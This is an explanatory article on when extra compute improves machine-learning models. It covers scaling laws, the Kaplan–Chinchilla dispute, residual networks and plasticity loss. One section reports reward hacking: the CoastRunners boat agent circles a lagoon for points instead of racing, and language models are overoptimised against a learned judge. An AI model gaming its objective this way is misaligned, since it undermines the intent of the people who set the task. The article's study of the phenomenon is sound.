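# When more compute helps and when it does not: misspecified objectives and faulty training setups in machine learning

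## What extra compute can buy and what can be set up wrongly

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data or feedback, without a programmer writing out the rules. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train such a program (a model) or to run it afterwards, measured in arithmetic operations or processor-hours. More compute has improved models so regularly that large AI companies now plan on further gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts their announced data-centre investments at hundreds of billions of dollars. But these gains also depend on people choosing well what the training aims at and how it runs, and extra compute does not by itself fix a bad choice of either.

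### How training works

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Training needs an objective, a formula that scores how well the model is doing. Usually the formula measures error and is called a loss, so lower is better. A language model's loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in a text.

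The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares it to looking for the lowest point of a landscape in complete darkness with only a ball to help. The searcher puts the ball down, lets it roll a little, stops it, and repeats. Each step changes each parameter θ to θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where J is the loss, ∂J/∂θ is the slope of the loss along that parameter, and ε is the step length, or learning rate. If ε is small enough, each step lowers the loss by roughly ε times the squared slope. If ε is too large, the terms this approximation ignores can outweigh this decrease, and the loss can go up. Even with a well-chosen ε, gradient descent leads only to a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not necessarily the lowest overall.

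Reinforcement learning trains a model, called a policy, without example answers. The policy tries an action or writes an output and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes the actions or outputs that received higher rewards more likely.

A training objective has to be a number that a computer can calculate. What designers want, the true objective, is seldom such a number. It is hard to write a formula for "helpful", for example. Designers therefore optimise something measurable instead, called a proxy objective. An objective is misspecified when the proxy ranks outcomes differently from the true objective.

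### Where the compute goes

Developers can use extra compute to train a larger model, train on more data, or run reinforcement learning for longer. They can also leave the model unchanged and let it search more when someone uses it, by reasoning at greater length or by producing many attempts and picking one. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes a shift from ever bigger models towards this last approach, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it widespread across developers. Longer search is also a form of optimisation. Its objective is the rule that picks the winning attempt, and that rule can be misspecified just as a reward can.

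### The basic scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from compute, model size or data. The basic one is

loss = E + a·C^(−b)

In the scaling law L(C) = E + a·C^(−b), L is loss, C is compute, and E is the floor that loss approaches as compute grows. For metrics where higher is better, the corresponding limit is a ceiling. The term a·C^(−b) is the loss that more compute can still remove, where a sets its size and b sets how fast it shrinks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem, because different experimental regimes give different slopes.

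The meaning of E is partly a matter of interpretation. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpret it as the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model, and the other term as the model's own remaining error. But they could not get a meaningful estimate of that entropy for natural language. In practice, E is a fitted constant specific to a dataset and training method.

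A worked example shows how the returns diminish. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, took a well-known 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, reconstructed 240 of its training runs from a published chart, and fitted

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Compute ties the two together: *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the common estimate C = 6·N·D. With C fixed, a bigger model has to make do with fewer tokens, so one fraction falls while the other rises, and the best split is the point where a small shift in either direction gains nothing. At that split both fractions shrink as the same power of C, which is how, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also sets out, a law in two variables becomes a law in compute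 alone. The exponent b is the product of the two fitted exponents divided by their sum, or about 0.178. Arithmetic from the fit then gives these values:

| Compute (operations) | Best model size | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 2.31 | 0.49 |
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 570 billion | 2.03 | 0.21 |
| 10^25 | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.91 | 0.09 |

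For a sense of scale, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 87,000 petaflop-hours, or roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. The first hundredfold increase in the table lowers the loss by 0.27. The next takes a hundred times as much compute and lowers it by 0.12. In the three rows, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10%, 13% and 15%, and the loss floor corresponds to 16%. Each halving of the gap between the loss and its floor takes about 49 times as much compute.

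Only the top row is within the range of the runs used for the fit, which went up to models of about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The standard error on E is 0.03, which is a third of the loss remaining above the floor in the bottom row.

Published exponents are hard to compare without knowing whether each fit includes a floor, E. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports an exponent of about 0.054 for compute without a floor, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules* finds about 0.05 in nearly every study that leaves it out. Henighan and colleagues, who included a floor for images, video and mathematics, got exponents between 0.10 and 0.19. Part of the gap comes from the formula alone. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted one family of language models with and without the floor, and the exponent for model size changed by nearly a factor of two.

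Sutton (2019) made the best-known argument for relying on curves like these in *The Bitter Lesson*, which predates most of them. He reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to him to scale without limit. The argument depends on having a usable objective. The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, but Sutton does not discuss what to do when no rules define the objective.

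### Three faults that people confuse

A scaled-up run may disappoint because the objective is wrong, the setup is wrong, or optimisation has stalled. In each case it can look as if the extra compute did not help, but the problems need different fixes.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of a wrong objective, a reinforcement-learning agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not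 finish the race, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

The optimisation worked. Circling scored more points than racing, so a longer training run would presumably have made the agent better at circling. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, describes the points as a shaping reward, a series of small rewards given on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based, which means roughly that every position has a fixed value, and the agent gains the difference when it moves to a higher-valued position and loses it when it moves to a lower-valued one. Under that rule a closed loop adds up to zero, so circling in the lagoon would have earned the agent nothing.

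Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score on the proxy objective in a way that does not serve the true one. The general worry dates back to a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give Goodhart's law in its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They call it an adage, which is about right, because it doesn't specify how quickly or at what point a measure stops being good, and taken literally it is too strong. OpenAI wrote in the same post that introduced the boat that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well. The boat example shows that reward hacking can happen, but a single agent in a single game is not enough to estimate how often it does.

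The training setup is everything other than the objective: architecture, learning rate, data, batch size, numerical precision, and algorithm. Hanada's notes contain a small example of a faulty setup. A perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron, adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold. No choice of weights makes it compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, because no single straight line can separate two opposite corners of a square from the other two. Even with a flawless objective and a year of training, the perceptron will get at most three of the four cases right. Three perceptrons arranged in two layers can get all four right.

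That perceptron is already doing as well as it can, so its optimisation has not stalled. Optimisation stalls when even the proxy objective stops improving although better solutions exist. Hanada imagines a set of animal photographs that includes several huskies in snow. Training might settle into a local minimum equivalent to the rule "snow means dog". If each step uses a small random batch of the photographs, the parameters can escape, because that minimum disappears whenever the batch contains no snowy huskies.

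Besiroglu and colleagues found that the optimiser used to fit the constants in the 2022 scaling-law study had stalled before converging. The team had averaged its errors over the data points instead of summing them, which put the loss on the wrong scale and made the optimiser stop too early. The resulting constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected fit implies about 20. Repeating the fit on resampled data did not expose the problem, because the repeats also stopped close to their starting values. Their results therefore agreed closely, giving error bars so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, when the team probably had fewer than 500. Setup faults can cause stalls, as this one did, which is one reason people confuse the two.

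A plot of the proxy score is not enough to tell the faults apart. With a misspecified objective the plot looks healthy, so someone has to measure the true result separately. With a setup fault the loss may still fall smoothly, and only a comparison run would reveal that it falls faster with other settings. A stalled run produces a flat line, but so does a model that has reached the lowest loss it can reach. Comparison runs matter most for very large training runs, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that extensive tuning is not feasible at that scale, so the checking has to be done on small runs.

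### Four responses to more compute

The type of fault does not reliably predict the outcome. A wrong objective may do no visible harm for a long time, and a bad setting may reduce performance slightly or ruin the training run. Outcomes therefore need to be described separately, by how the result we actually want changes as compute grows.

Gains may continue as compute increases. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase by fitting the basic law, including the floor, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction, made shortly after the run began and without using partial results, was accurate. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve most of the problems in a set of short programming tasks. These predictions were good except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did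 worse than predicted. This is strong evidence that a carefully built setup can scale predictably, though it comes from the developer and concerns a single large run.

Gains may also continue at a worse rate. In the formula, a poor setup can raise a or lower b, and lowering b is more serious. With the constants from the worked example, if a is 10% too high, reaching the same loss takes about 70% more compute at any scale. If b is half what it could be, a hundredfold increase in compute leaves 66% of the removable loss instead of 44%, and the gap widens with every further increase. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) cites recent studies in which most modelling and optimisation techniques shifted the error by an offset without changing the exponent. If ordinary mistakes behave like ordinary improvements, most of them have a bounded effect, and the rare ones that lower the exponent do the most damage.

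Gains may also stop at a low ceiling, as they do for the lone perceptron and in reinforcement-learning runs whose scores follow a curve that flattens out. Data can set the ceiling too. Henighan and colleagues found that models with a billion parameters were already nearly perfect at predicting photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. More compute could improve those predictions almost no further, and modeling full-size photographs required different data. But useful gains can continue after the loss flattens. When the same researchers retrained their image models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size even after the original loss had begun to level off.

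Finally, the true result may improve and then get worse. No positive values of E, a and b can describe this, because the formula always decreases. Gao and colleagues optimised language models against a learned imitation of a judge, then scored the outputs with the judge itself, which was another model rather than a panel of people. The judge's score rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation.

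Results can also get worse with scale and then recover. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, collected several such cases. One task tested whether models could judge if a bet was worth taking given what the bettor knew beforehand, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the decline on it. A decline across a few small models is therefore weak evidence of how a much larger one will perform.

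## How mis-set small experiments skewed early language-model scaling

Developers use experiments on small models to choose the size of a very large training run, so a fault in those experiments can spoil the large run even if it is otherwise set up correctly. This happened to language models between 2020 and 2022. The objective was sound and losses kept falling as developers added compute, but they used that compute to train models that were too large on too little text.

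### The advice of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Most runs used batches of 524,288 tokens and the same learning-rate schedule. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 3,000 steps, a phase called warmup, then decayed to zero by step 250,000, after about 131 billion tokens. To find the best model size for a given amount of compute, the team compared the models' losses at the point where each had used that amount.

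Kaplan and colleagues modeled the best number of parameters, N, as a power law in compute, C, with N ∝ C^a. Their raw measurements gave a ≈ 0.88. They knew that one batch size could not suit every run, and correcting for this lowered the exponent to 0.73. Since C is roughly 6·N·D, the number of training tokens, D, then grows only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore be about five times larger and trained on about twice the data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

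"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its trends could not all hold. Because data grew so slowly with compute, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss the data trend allowed. The paper put the crossing at about 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. Within two years, DeepMind had trained Gopher with about 6 × 10^23 operations.

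By then the advice had shaped several large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, Gopher had 280 billion and was trained on the same amount, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion and was trained on 270 billion. Tokens per parameter fell from 1.7 for GPT-3 to 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, returned to the question at DeepMind with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They matched the learning-rate decay to the length of each run and estimated the exponent in three ways:

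- They trained each model size for four different lengths and picked out the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave 0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and located the bottom of the resulting valley in the loss. This gave 0.49.
- They fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters and data, which gave 0.46.

Besiroglu and colleagues later found that the fit behind the third estimate had stopped too early. Pearce and Song (2024) calculate in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that the corrected constants give an exponent of 0.51. All three methods therefore point to an exponent of about one half, so parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

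These methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. Hoffmann's team trained a model, Chinchilla, at the upper end of that range and compared it with Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
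| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four MMLU subjects and four BIG-bench tasks. It also took much less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

The comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla used a better optimiser and a slightly different tokenizer and data mix, and its training text, over four times as long, was more likely to include test material. Hoffmann's team also had only these two comparable runs at large scale. But those differences seem too small to explain such a consistent gap, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) cites several later projects that also got better results from Chinchilla's allocation.

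### What the wrong exponent cost

The table shows how each exponent would divide the increase if a team multiplied the compute of a well-balanced run by 100. The last two columns are calculated from Besiroglu's corrected fit, and "removable loss" means the loss above the floor.

| Exponent for model size | Parameters | Data | Removable loss left | Compute used, relative to the least that reaches the same loss |
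|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | × 58 | × 1.7 | 52% | 2.6 |
| 0.73 | × 29 | × 3.5 | 47% | 1.4 |
| 0.50 | × 10 | × 10 | 44% | 1.0 |

The loss falls a long way in every row. Someone watching only the loss would correctly conclude that scaling was working, but would not see that each unit of compute reduced the loss by less than it could have.

Small mistakes in model size waste little compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A wrong exponent is more serious because the error in model size grows with scale. After a second hundredfold increase at 0.73, the value in the last column would be 3.8. Eventually the shortage of data becomes the main limit, and the removable loss shrinks more slowly with compute, as C^(−0.10) instead of C^(−0.18).

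The same fit predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. It also implies that a run with a better split between model size and training data could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute, though this estimate is rough because both models are far larger than any used in the fit. Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, so a small difference in loss reveals little about its practical value.

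### Where the small experiments went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate decay had skewed Kaplan's results. When a schedule is designed for 131 billion tokens, the learning rate is still high after 10 billion, and the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. Kaplan's loss measurements from partway through long runs would therefore have made short training look less useful than it is. Kaplan's team had tested different schedules and found that the choice hardly mattered. But they tested them on a model with 3 million parameters and drew the conclusion for models trained to convergence, even though they advised stopping well before convergence.

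Porian and colleagues tested this explanation by rebuilding the 2020 experiment and correcting it step by step. They analysed more than 900 training runs with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text.

| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 setup | 0.84 | 0.86 | 8 to 1,536 |
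| Last-layer operations counted | 0.71 | 0.70 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned by size, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 | 14 to 16 |

**Uncounted operations.** A language model's last layer calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in these experiments. Kaplan's team left the embedding table, which converts tokens into vectors, out of the parameter count because this gave cleaner trends. They also left out the last layer's operations, perhaps because that layer shared its weights with the table. Looking up a vector takes almost no computation, but the last layer requires a full matrix multiplication, which accounts for 8% of the operations in Porian's largest model and 94% in the smallest.

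Undercounting parameters pushes the exponent towards 1 when the fraction missed shrinks as models grow. If the best model size really grows tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold, the true exponent is 0.50. But if the count misses four-fifths of the small model's parameters and none of the large one's, model size appears to grow fiftyfold and compute five-hundredfold, which gives an exponent of 0.63.

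The warmup lasted 3,000 steps, which took 1.57 billion tokens at the 2020 batch size. For the smaller models, that was close to or more than the best total amount of training text. They had to train past their best stopping point to finish the warmup, so small budgets seemed to call for tiny models and a lot of data. At larger budgets, the best number of tokens grew slowly, and almost all further compute seemed to belong in model size. Porian's team gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters, which lowered the exponent to 0.60.

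The optimiser settings were also untuned, and at the fixed batch size the small models reached their compute budgets after only a few hundred steps. Porian's team searched for better settings on models of up to 108 million parameters and extended the pattern to larger ones. This gave the 5-million-parameter model a batch size of about 41,000 tokens and a learning rate of 0.013, and the 901-million-parameter model a batch size of 1.3 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.0024. With these settings, the exponent was 0.50 on one dataset and 0.52 on the other. Extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, the RefinedWeb result predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

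This also explains the two numbers from 2020. Kaplan's correction for batch size addressed roughly this last problem but left the undercount and the long warmup in place. When Porian's team used the tuned settings but brought both of those back, they got 0.72, almost exactly the published 0.73.

Learning-rate decay had little effect on the split. Matching it to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. Decay does lower the loss, including at the larger scales tested, so developers still have good reason to use it. Hoffmann's explanation could be partly right if "learning rate schedule" includes warmup, but Porian's team think it meant decay, because the supporting experiments varied only decay. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the error to Kaplan's reliance on the early part of training. That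 can't fully explain the error, because Porian's final experiment also took its readings partway through runs.

Porian's team chose their optimiser settings using runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio associated with Chinchilla, which might have biased their result towards that ratio. They argue that the effect is small, since the original settings already suited small models trained on more data and the tuned settings worked similarly on a second dataset. Their models are also much smaller than Hoffmann's, so the agreement at Chinchilla's scale is an extrapolation.

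The usual checks would not have exposed the faults. On RefinedWeb, the power law fitted the copy of the 2020 setup with an R² of 0.999, against 0.997 for the fully corrected version. The two setups also have nearly the same curve of best loss against compute, because the poor settings raised the loss of small models while the undercount made their compute look smaller. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest scales but barely changed it at the largest. The same settings would have done little direct harm to a model the size of Gopher, but they skewed the small-scale results from which developers extrapolated by several orders of magnitude.

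### How far the two explanations agree

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They rewrote Hoffmann's loss formula to exclude embedding parameters and simulated 20 models across Kaplan's size range. A power law fitted to the simulated results had an exponent of 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones. With embedding parameters excluded, the true relationship is a curve that can be mistaken for a power law over a limited range.

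They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Using one learning rate for every size, instead of the best rate for each, raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58. Switching from Kaplan's decay scheme to Hoffmann's raised it from 0.46 to 0.49, the opposite of what Hoffmann's team had expected.

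The two groups agree that the way parameters were counted was a major cause, that learning rates need to be tuned to model size, and that learning-rate decay was not a cause. They disagree about how much remains to be explained, because Pearce and Song treat the parameter count, combined with small models, as the main cause and find no separate problem with warmup. Porian's team think this is why Pearce and Song reproduced the corrected 0.73 and not the raw 0.88.

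Porian et al.'s evidence is stronger on this point. Their experiments used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's, roughly matching the 2020 study, and they changed the warmup directly. Pearce and Song's simulation applies a formula fitted to models with at least 44 million parameters to models with fewer than a thousand parameters. Their calculation still shows that a choice of units can produce most of the discrepancy, even without any fault in the training.

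According to Porian and colleagues, the 2020 experiments by Henighan and colleagues on images, video and other data used the same undercount and a similarly long warmup, and their results were roughly consistent with 0.73. Because the two studies shared these faults, their agreement was not independent support for that figure.

### What the ratio of 20 now means

People usually summarize Hoffmann's result as 20 training tokens per parameter, but the exponent near one half has held up better than that ratio. Porian and colleagues describe one later project that found higher ratios best for its own models. They also describe another, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that found an exponent of 0.58 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the data. Porian's team got 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the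 best model size curve below their straight-line fit at high compute, and warned that they might still be overestimating it.

As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, a ratio of 20 is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers usually have more to consider, and they now often train small models far beyond that ratio on purpose because smaller models are cheaper to run. By Besiroglu's fit, a model half the ideal size can reach the same loss with 2.5 times the data and about 26% more training compute. It then needs half as much compute for each token it processes, so its total compute is lower once it has processed more than about 1.6 times as many tokens as the larger model would have trained on.

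## Deep networks that stalled when made larger or trained longer

The faulty setup of 2020 wasted compute, but the loss still fell as developers added more. Other setup faults have been worse, because adding layers or training longer raised the networks' error on their own training objective, even when that objective was sound.

### Deeper networks with higher training error

A neural network processes its input in layers, each transforming the output of the one before, and its depth is the number of layers. By 2015 the leading image classifiers had 16 to 30 layers, and adding more seemed an obvious use for extra compute. He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research tried this in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), using ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They compared "plain" networks with versions that had residual connections,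 which add the input of a block of layers to its output.

| Layers | Operations per image | Error, plain | Error, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 billion | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 billion | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The deeper networks did twice as much calculation for each image as the shallower ones. The extra depth raised the plain network's error by 0.6 percentage points and lowered the residual network's by almost three.

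The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. Training error rose as the plain networks grew from 20 layers to 56, and a 110-layer plain network had an error above 60%. With residual connections, test error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56 and to 6.43% at 110, the best of five runs at that depth.

The 34-layer plain network did worse than the 18-layer one even on the training images, and did so throughout training. Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if it had copied the trained 18 layers and set its 16 extra layers to the identity function, which passes input along unchanged. It would then have given the same outputs and had the same error. Gradient descent found no solution as good as this, so the optimisation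 had stalled.

Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that the problem came from vanishing gradients, the usual explanation, in which the training signal shrinks towards zero as it passes back through the layers. Their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, and the gradients they measured had not shrunk in this way. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem. They guessed that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but left the cause for later work.

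Residual networks addressed the stall by changing what each block of layers has to learn. If the best output for an input x is H(x), a plain block must produce H(x) from scratch. A residual block outputs F(x) + x, so its layers only have to learn the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x. If a block should turn 5.0 into 5.1, the residual layers need to produce 0.1. If it should leave its input unchanged, training can push the residual layers' weights towards zero, whereas a plain block has to reconstruct the input through several nonlinear steps. The shortcut that adds x to the output has no parameters and needs almost no computation. In trained networks, residual layers generally had weaker outputs than plain ones, and weaker still in deeper networks, which fits this account.

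Adding layers can raise test error even in a network with residual connections. A 1,202-layer residual network got its training error on CIFAR-10 below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, higher than that of a 110-layer version. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, as the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images. Test error also rose with depth in the plain networks, so it cannot by itself distinguish the two problems. The plain networks needed a different architecture, whereas this one probably needed more data or stronger limits on its weights.

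Later work partly explained why deeper networks could train poorly. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) plotted the loss around trained networks and found that, without shortcut connections, the surface changed from a nearly smooth bowl to a chaotic shape once the networks were deep enough. In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers in simplified networks made the training loss about 3.5 times worse without shortcuts and 1.5 times worse with them. The learning rate may account for some of that gap, because the 44-layer network without shortcuts trained only at a tenth of the rate used for the others.

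### Networks that stop learning after long training

Longer training can also cause a stall. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, studied networks that learn one task after another. A network loses plasticity when it becomes worse at learning new things, which is a separate problem from forgetting old ones.

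In their main experiment, the researchers turned ImageNet into a long series of small tasks. Each task was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, with 1,200 training images and 200 test images. They trained the network for 250 passes through the training images, tested it and moved on to another pair. Between tasks they reset the output layer's weights and kept the rest. Since the tasks did not get harder over time, a fall in accuracy meant that the network had become worse at learning.

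The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Accuracy declined greatly at every learning rate reported, and residual connections did not prevent this. In a second experiment, an 18-layer residual network learned 100 image categories, five at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same categories, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

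The third experiment is closest to running a training job for longer. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned to walk through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm also used on language models, and the task never changed. Average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing every episode. Such experiments usually stop at around 3 million steps, so a typical study would have ended before the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both forgetting and lost plasticity, meaning that the agent lost a good way of walking and then could not learn another.

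**Suspected causes.** The only thing that differs between the first task and the thousandth is the network's weights, so the researchers looked at how these had changed. On a series of scrambled handwritten-digit tasks they found three trends:

- Some units "died", meaning that they output zero for every image. A dead unit passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. Up to a quarter of units were dead after 800 tasks.
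- The average weight grew, which can slow gradient descent by making the loss much steeper in some directions than in others.
- Units became redundant, so the network started each new task with fewer distinct features to build on.

These trends accompany the decline but do not fully explain it. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches units off during training, worsened plasticity loss but left all three measures about the same as in ordinary training. Normalisation improved accuracy on the early tasks but led to a sharper fall later, so a short trial would have favoured the setting that did worse in the long run. Adam, the default optimiser in much of deep reinforcement learning, did particularly badly.

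Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which trains a network as usual but gradually replaces its least useful units. Each unit has a usefulness score, a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Periodically, the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit in a layer new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change hardly disturbs what the network has learned. New units are exempt from replacement for a while, because they would otherwise be replaced at once. In the 100-category experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

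This small change removed the loss of plasticity in both image experiments. On the 5,000th pair of ImageNet categories, the network reached its best accuracy in 10 passes through the data, while a freshly initialised network took about 125. Its final accuracy was only slightly better than the fresh network's, so the main benefit was faster training. With a small penalty on large weights added, the ant kept improving through all 50 million steps. A weight penalty alone also prevented much of the damage, but in the ant experiments it had to be so strong that it kept the agent from learning better ways of walking. But continual backpropagation's results in reinforcement learning depended heavily on the replacement rate, and the method does not address forgetting.

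### Does plasticity loss affect language models?

The networks in those experiments were small, and larger ones lose plasticity more slowly. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings. The models trained on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

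Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle in the 5-million- and 12-million-parameter models, but only after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model. By then that model had seen 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per parameter, far more than the 20 per parameter associated with Chinchilla. Before the decline, earlier training had helped the models, especially the largest.

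Plasticity began to fall later in bigger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. If that trend holds, larger models will start losing plasticity after fewer tokens per parameter. This extrapolates a long way, from 314 million parameters to the hundreds of billions in the largest models, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause that would support it. They observed the same decline when all the languages were mixed together throughout training, so it does not require abrupt switches between tasks.

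Researchers still dispute how much abrupt task changes contribute to plasticity loss. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that most research exaggerates the loss by changing tasks suddenly, and reports less of it when tasks change gradually. Dohare and colleagues had included one slowly changing problem and still saw errors rise with all six activation functions they tried, though the learning network had only five hidden units. The evidence that plasticity loss harms a single ordinary pretraining run is weak. It is much stronger for systems that must keep learning for a long time, especially through reinforcement learning, where the agent's changing behaviour keeps changing its data.

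### Making depth pay in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning networks that control simulated robots usually have only two to five layers, because earlier attempts to add more helped little or made performance worse. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) changed several parts of the setup at once and got large gains from adding layers.

The agents had to reach a commanded goal, such as a spot on the far side of a maze, with no demonstrations and no rewards for partial progress. The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains a critic to pick out, from a set of possible goals, the one the agent later reached after taking a given action in a given state. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic associates with the commanded goal. The critic's task is classification, like next-token prediction, and it has a correct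 answer to learn from even when the agent misses its goal.

The deep versions also needed residual connections, layer normalisation and a smooth activation function called Swish. Removing the normalisation made results much worse, and replacing Swish with the more common ReLU weakened the gains from depth. Fast simulators supplied 100 to 400 million steps of fresh experience per run. The scores below are the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal. The last column is calculated from the reported training times.

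| Task | Score, 4 layers | Score, 64 layers | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.0 times |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 4.7 times |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 5.5 times |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 7.4 times |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 4.0 times |

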